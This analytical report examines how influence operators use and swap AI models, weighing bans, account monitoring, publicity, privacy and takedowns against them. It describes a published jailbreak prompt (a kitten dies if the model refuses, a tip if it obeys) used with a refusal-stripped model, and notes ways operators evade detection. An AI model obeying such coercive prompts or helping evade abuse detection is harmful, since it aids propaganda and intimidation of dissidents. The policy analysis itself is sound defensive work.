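In 2024 a political network in the United States also changed AI models. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) identified at least 686 X accounts in the network, which mostly supported Republican candidates by replying to other people's posts. Linvill and Warren think a domestic group probably ran the accounts, so the case involves the same technique but probably not a state operation.

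The network seems to have first used an OpenAI model. One reply to Senator Sherrod Brown in May 2024 contained the words "I'm an AI language model trained by OpenAI". In June the operators switched to Dolphin, an open-weight model modified to refuse fewer requests. Parts of their instructions also ended up in posts. They had apparently used a published prompt in which a kitten dies if Dolphin refuses and Dolphin receives a $2,000 tip whenever it obeys.

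The switch didn't reduce the network's output. Daily posts increased markedly from mid-June, although the presidential debate later that month may explain much of the increase. By mid-September the network had made more than 130,000 posts and received about 5,600 likes and reposts, or one for every 23 posts. Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024) also reported low engagement. Linvill and Warren don't compare the replies written by the two models, so we can't tell whether the switch made the replies less convincing.

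They don't explain the switch to Dolphin either. OpenAI may have banned the operators, its model may have refused too many requests, or Dolphin may have been cheaper. OpenAI declined to comment on the network, according to *An AI-Powered Bot Army on X Spread Pro-Trump and Pro-GOP Propaganda*, an NBC News story in Reader Supported News.

These cases show that operators can easily return or change models. The cases are weaker evidence that bans cause these moves, because only those by Stop News, STORM-2035 and A2Z followed a ban that OpenAI has confirmed, and the A2Z actor may already have been using Claude.

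### How much does a switch cost?

Recorded Future thinks local models made CopyCop's work worse. In February 2025, one of its supposed American news sites published a paragraph of model output that discussed the request to rewrite an article and included the model's knowledge cutoff date. The operators also seemed to have trouble getting text in a format their software could process. Removing a model's refusals can make it less reliable at following instructions, which might explain both problems.

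But the same kind of mistake happened with OpenAI's models. DC Weekly accidentally published notes from GPT-3, and the American network posted a message that named OpenAI. Much of the trouble therefore probably comes from publishing text that nobody has read. The models CopyCop probably used were also small enough to run on a laptop, and a government that can pay for servers could run better ones.

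By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and only months behind the best closed ones. The police-linked user's last appearance in OpenAI's report is from October 2025, more than a year earlier, so these models have probably overtaken the version of ChatGPT that the user lost access to, at least for ordinary writing.

A small model on an office computer should be able to edit a status report in Chinese almost as well as ChatGPT. The user would also no longer need a VPN or have to worry about an American company reading the text.

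Switching to an open-weight model could hamper an operator more in difficult work, such as programming or running hundreds of personas for months with little supervision. Small errors add up over a long series of steps, so a slightly better model may finish a job that another one fails. Even then, a ban denies the operator the newest abilities only until open-weight models catch up. If they are six months behind, the delay is at most about six months, and less if the operator gets back in with a new account.

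Chinese police might not need an uncensored model for much of their propaganda, because Chinese developers already train their models to follow the Communist Party's line on sensitive subjects. Dougan, by contrast, disliked Western models because their answers didn't suit Russia. The Chinese models might still refuse to write threats or sexual insults, but staff could write those themselves.

### Ban or watch?

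If a ban barely hinders an operator, a company might learn more by leaving the account open. For example, if OpenAI had banned the account immediately after the refusal, investigators would probably have missed the hashtag that led them to the Takaichi campaign.

The user revealed the hashtag and may have got one or more polished reports in return. That was little help to give, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it was watching the account at the time, so the benefit of learning the hashtag may have been accidental.

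Leaving an account open to watch it would be harder to justify if ChatGPT were giving the user more valuable help. Anthropic banned a user who was building a surveillance platform for the Persian Gulf before the platform was running. If Anthropic had waited to learn who the customers were, the user might have finished the software, and a later ban could not have taken it away.

Targets could suffer too. Investigators might read that operators plan to send thousands of false complaints about a dissident next week. A warning would help the dissident prepare, but it might also reveal that someone was reading the operators' chats. If the company says nothing and X restricts the dissident's account, the company has let the harm happen to gather more information. OpenAI doesn't say whether it warned any of the people in the user's reports.

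A company can also learn only a limited amount by waiting to ban an account. The user stopped sending requests for a time after the refusal and might not have come back. Operators who suspect that someone is watching could feed investigators false information, although nothing suggests that this user did.

Watching an account briefly before closing it seems reasonable when the chatbot's help is trivial and each new request helps investigators find more fake accounts. If someone is in danger or the user is getting help that is hard to replace, the company should close the account at once. In the Chinese user's case, finding the hashtag probably justified letting the user edit reports for a few more weeks. Several months would be much harder to justify, because investigators would learn less from each further report than they had from the first ones.

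OpenAI could make its choices easier to judge by publishing the dates it found and banned the account. Outsiders could then tell whether the user kept access after the refusal because OpenAI had not yet noticed the account, was watching it, or was slow to ban it.

### Does publicity drive operators into hiding?

When OpenAI publishes a case, other operators also learn how people get caught. If they then move their work to local models, OpenAI will know less about them.

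Operators seem to pay attention. Some scammers in Cambodia asked ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, which many people associated with AI writing. OpenAI writes that large scam centres often restart with a few changes after a disruption. The drop in Stop News' AI images after Meta's and OpenAI's disclosures might be another example.

Publicity hasn't stopped some users from putting internal reports into ChatGPT. OpenAI exposed Sneer Review's performance review in June 2025, but the police-linked user was still sending ChatGPT status reports that October. OpenAI described those reports in detail in February 2026, yet the Russians behind Dark Clark later used ChatGPT for reports that covered events in May.

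These operators may not read OpenAI's publications, or they may care more about finishing their paperwork. Others may have read about Sneer Review and moved to DeepSeek, but nobody can measure how many did.

Moving to a local model hides the prompts but not the whole operation. Linvill and Warren used only public posts to learn which model the American network was using and some of its instructions. Recorded Future traced CopyCop through website registrations, shared servers and text that the model had left in articles. Researchers can still find accounts that post the same hashtag or were all created on one day. They would be much less likely to learn about staffing, offline intimidation or an unfinished plan to use forged court papers, because these left few public traces.

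Companies can reduce the risk by keeping their detection methods secret, as OpenAI did in the Chinese case, but then outsiders can't judge how often the companies accuse the wrong people.

On balance, publishing seems worth the risk here. The network already had local models when the user wrote the reports, so staying silent would not have let OpenAI see most of the network's AI work. The case for silence would be stronger if a network did nearly everything through ChatGPT and could easily leave.

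### The privacy objection

OpenAI had to examine what this user had typed to catch them. The same access lets it examine the chats of people who have done nothing wrong, including the dissidents it wants to protect. A dissident might ask ChatGPT to translate a threatening message or draft a police complaint. Those chats could contain relatives' names, an address, and many of the same words as the operators' reports.

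Even a very accurate filter would flag far more innocent people than operators. Suppose one user in a million works for a covert operation, and the filter catches 99% of these operators but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Among a billion users, it would flag 990 operators and about a million innocent people. If staff read all the flagged chats, roughly a thousand innocent people would lose some privacy for every operator found.

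OpenAI replies that it looks for patterns of behaviour rather than judging single exchanges. This should reduce wrongful bans, but it can also mean reading more of a person's history, which leaves them with less privacy.

Investigators don't have to read every chat. Software can narrow the search first, so that staff open a person's chats only after a specific sign of abuse, such as a match with a known fake account. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many people it looked at before it found the police-linked user. That number would help outsiders judge whether the intrusion was proportionate.

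The operators' victims also have privacy interests. Status reports and scam records contain information about people who never agreed to share it with OpenAI. In one Cambodian case, scammers had ChatGPT produce a table listing each victim's identity and the amount the scammers hoped to take. OpenAI blacked out parts of the table before publishing it. In the Chinese case, OpenAI named several dissidents, most of them already public figures, but did not say whether it had asked them first.

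If a company shares information with governments, a person it wrongly identifies as an operator could come under police investigation instead of just losing an account. Companies should therefore have stronger evidence before contacting the police than before closing an account, unless someone is in immediate danger.

People who want more privacy can run an open-weight model on their own computer, and operators escape detection the same way. A dissident with an old phone and no technical help is less likely than a police force to be able to do this.

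The privacy objection justifies limiting who can read chats and for what purpose, but it doesn't justify ignoring abuse altogether, since this user was describing a campaign to frighten people into silence. Searching this one account produced information about hundreds of staff and many targets, which is an unusually large benefit for the intrusion that we know about.

### OpenAI's 2025 decision on persuasion

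OpenAI has relied more on usage rules and investigations since April 2025, when it changed its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tracks severe risks from its models. An earlier version listed persuasion as one of four risk categories, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI rated each from low to critical so that it could add safeguards as the danger grew.

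OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does not include persuasion among the three areas it tracks. When it announced the framework, OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through the *Model Spec*, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

Some critics objected to the removal. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be "shifting its approach" and might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory matter or cover it in its usage rules. He said AI's persuasive abilities in politics were still a contested issue.

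The change probably made no difference to what the police-linked user got from ChatGPT, because a persuasion test measures whether a model can change people's minds and the user mostly wanted a report edited. ChatGPT refused the Takaichi plan and OpenAI later banned the account, so the new approach did at least part of what the company had promised.

A company can ban accounts only after people have begun to misuse a model, and only if its investigators notice. A test before release could show that a new model is much more persuasive than the last one, which would give the company time to add safeguards or delay the release. Experiments since the decision have strengthened the argument for such tests, especially the finding that AI can beat champion debaters in text conversations.

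Testing how persuasive models are would do little about networks like the Chinese one. If OpenAI held back a very persuasive model, the operators could keep using DeepSeek, and they would lack readers whichever model they used. The tests would matter more for operations that hold long conversations with people, where a better model helps more.

### Takedowns, identity checks and prosecutions

Other measures affect parts of an operation that a ChatGPT ban can't reach.

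| Measure | What the operator loses | What the operator can do next |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT ban | Help with writing, images or code | Open a new account or use another model |
| Platform takedown | Fake accounts and any followers | Open new accounts and start again |
| Identity checks | Easy anonymous access | Use another person's identity or a local model |
| Criminal charges | Safe travel, and helpers whom police can arrest | Continue from a country that won't hand them over |

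Takedowns hurt propaganda most, because followers are harder to replace than text. In another of OpenAI's February 2026 cases, a likely Russian user who wrote about African politics had a Facebook Page with some 3,000 followers until Meta removed it. Three newer Pages had almost none. The user could ask a chatbot for another article at any time, but might need months to regain those followers.

Large takedown numbers can be misleading, because removing accounts that nobody reads makes a platform cleaner but barely affects public opinion. In 2026 X said it had found a Chinese bot farm with 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had criticised American data centres. Linvill looked for the posts and identified at least 59 accounts, with 90 posts between them and no engagement, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*.

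Operators also prepare for takedowns. The Chinese group that wrote about data centres planned to keep its accounts' activity separate so that Facebook would not notice they were connected. CopyCop put copies of its websites at other addresses. Takedowns therefore create extra work for operators, even those who recover.

Identity checks would make it harder to return to ChatGPT after a ban. OpenAI could ask for official ID, at least from people who want to use its most capable models or whose accounts look suspicious. This might stop a lone officer who uses ChatGPT without permission, but a state agency could pay someone abroad to open the account, much as the Russian operators hired researchers in Latin America.

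Universal identity checks would also expose many people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. A dissident in China who reaches ChatGPT through a VPN would have to prove their identity to an American company, and a leak could endanger them. The police would still have their local models. Checks limited to suspicious accounts would do less harm, but they would need the same monitoring that raises the privacy objection.

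Prosecutors can reach people whom companies can't, provided those people are in a country where police will arrest them. The 34 Chinese officers charged in 2023 were out of reach, but helpers in the United States, such as the two men accused of organising the harassment of Hui Bo, are easier to bring to court. Arresting local helpers is especially useful against physical intimidation, because an officer in China needs someone in Los Angeles to put a tracking device on a car there.

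Charges may take years and require evidence that can stand up in court. OpenAI's logs might help investigators find suspects, but a user's boast in a status report doesn't prove that a crime took place. Prosecutors would still need the forged papers, the threatening messages or a witness.

Platforms could also protect the targets directly. X could have a person review mass complaints before it restricts a dissident's account, and it could remove lookalike accounts faster. Human review would make false reports less useful, whether an officer, ChatGPT or Qwen had written them, but neither measure would stop police from visiting a dissident's parents.
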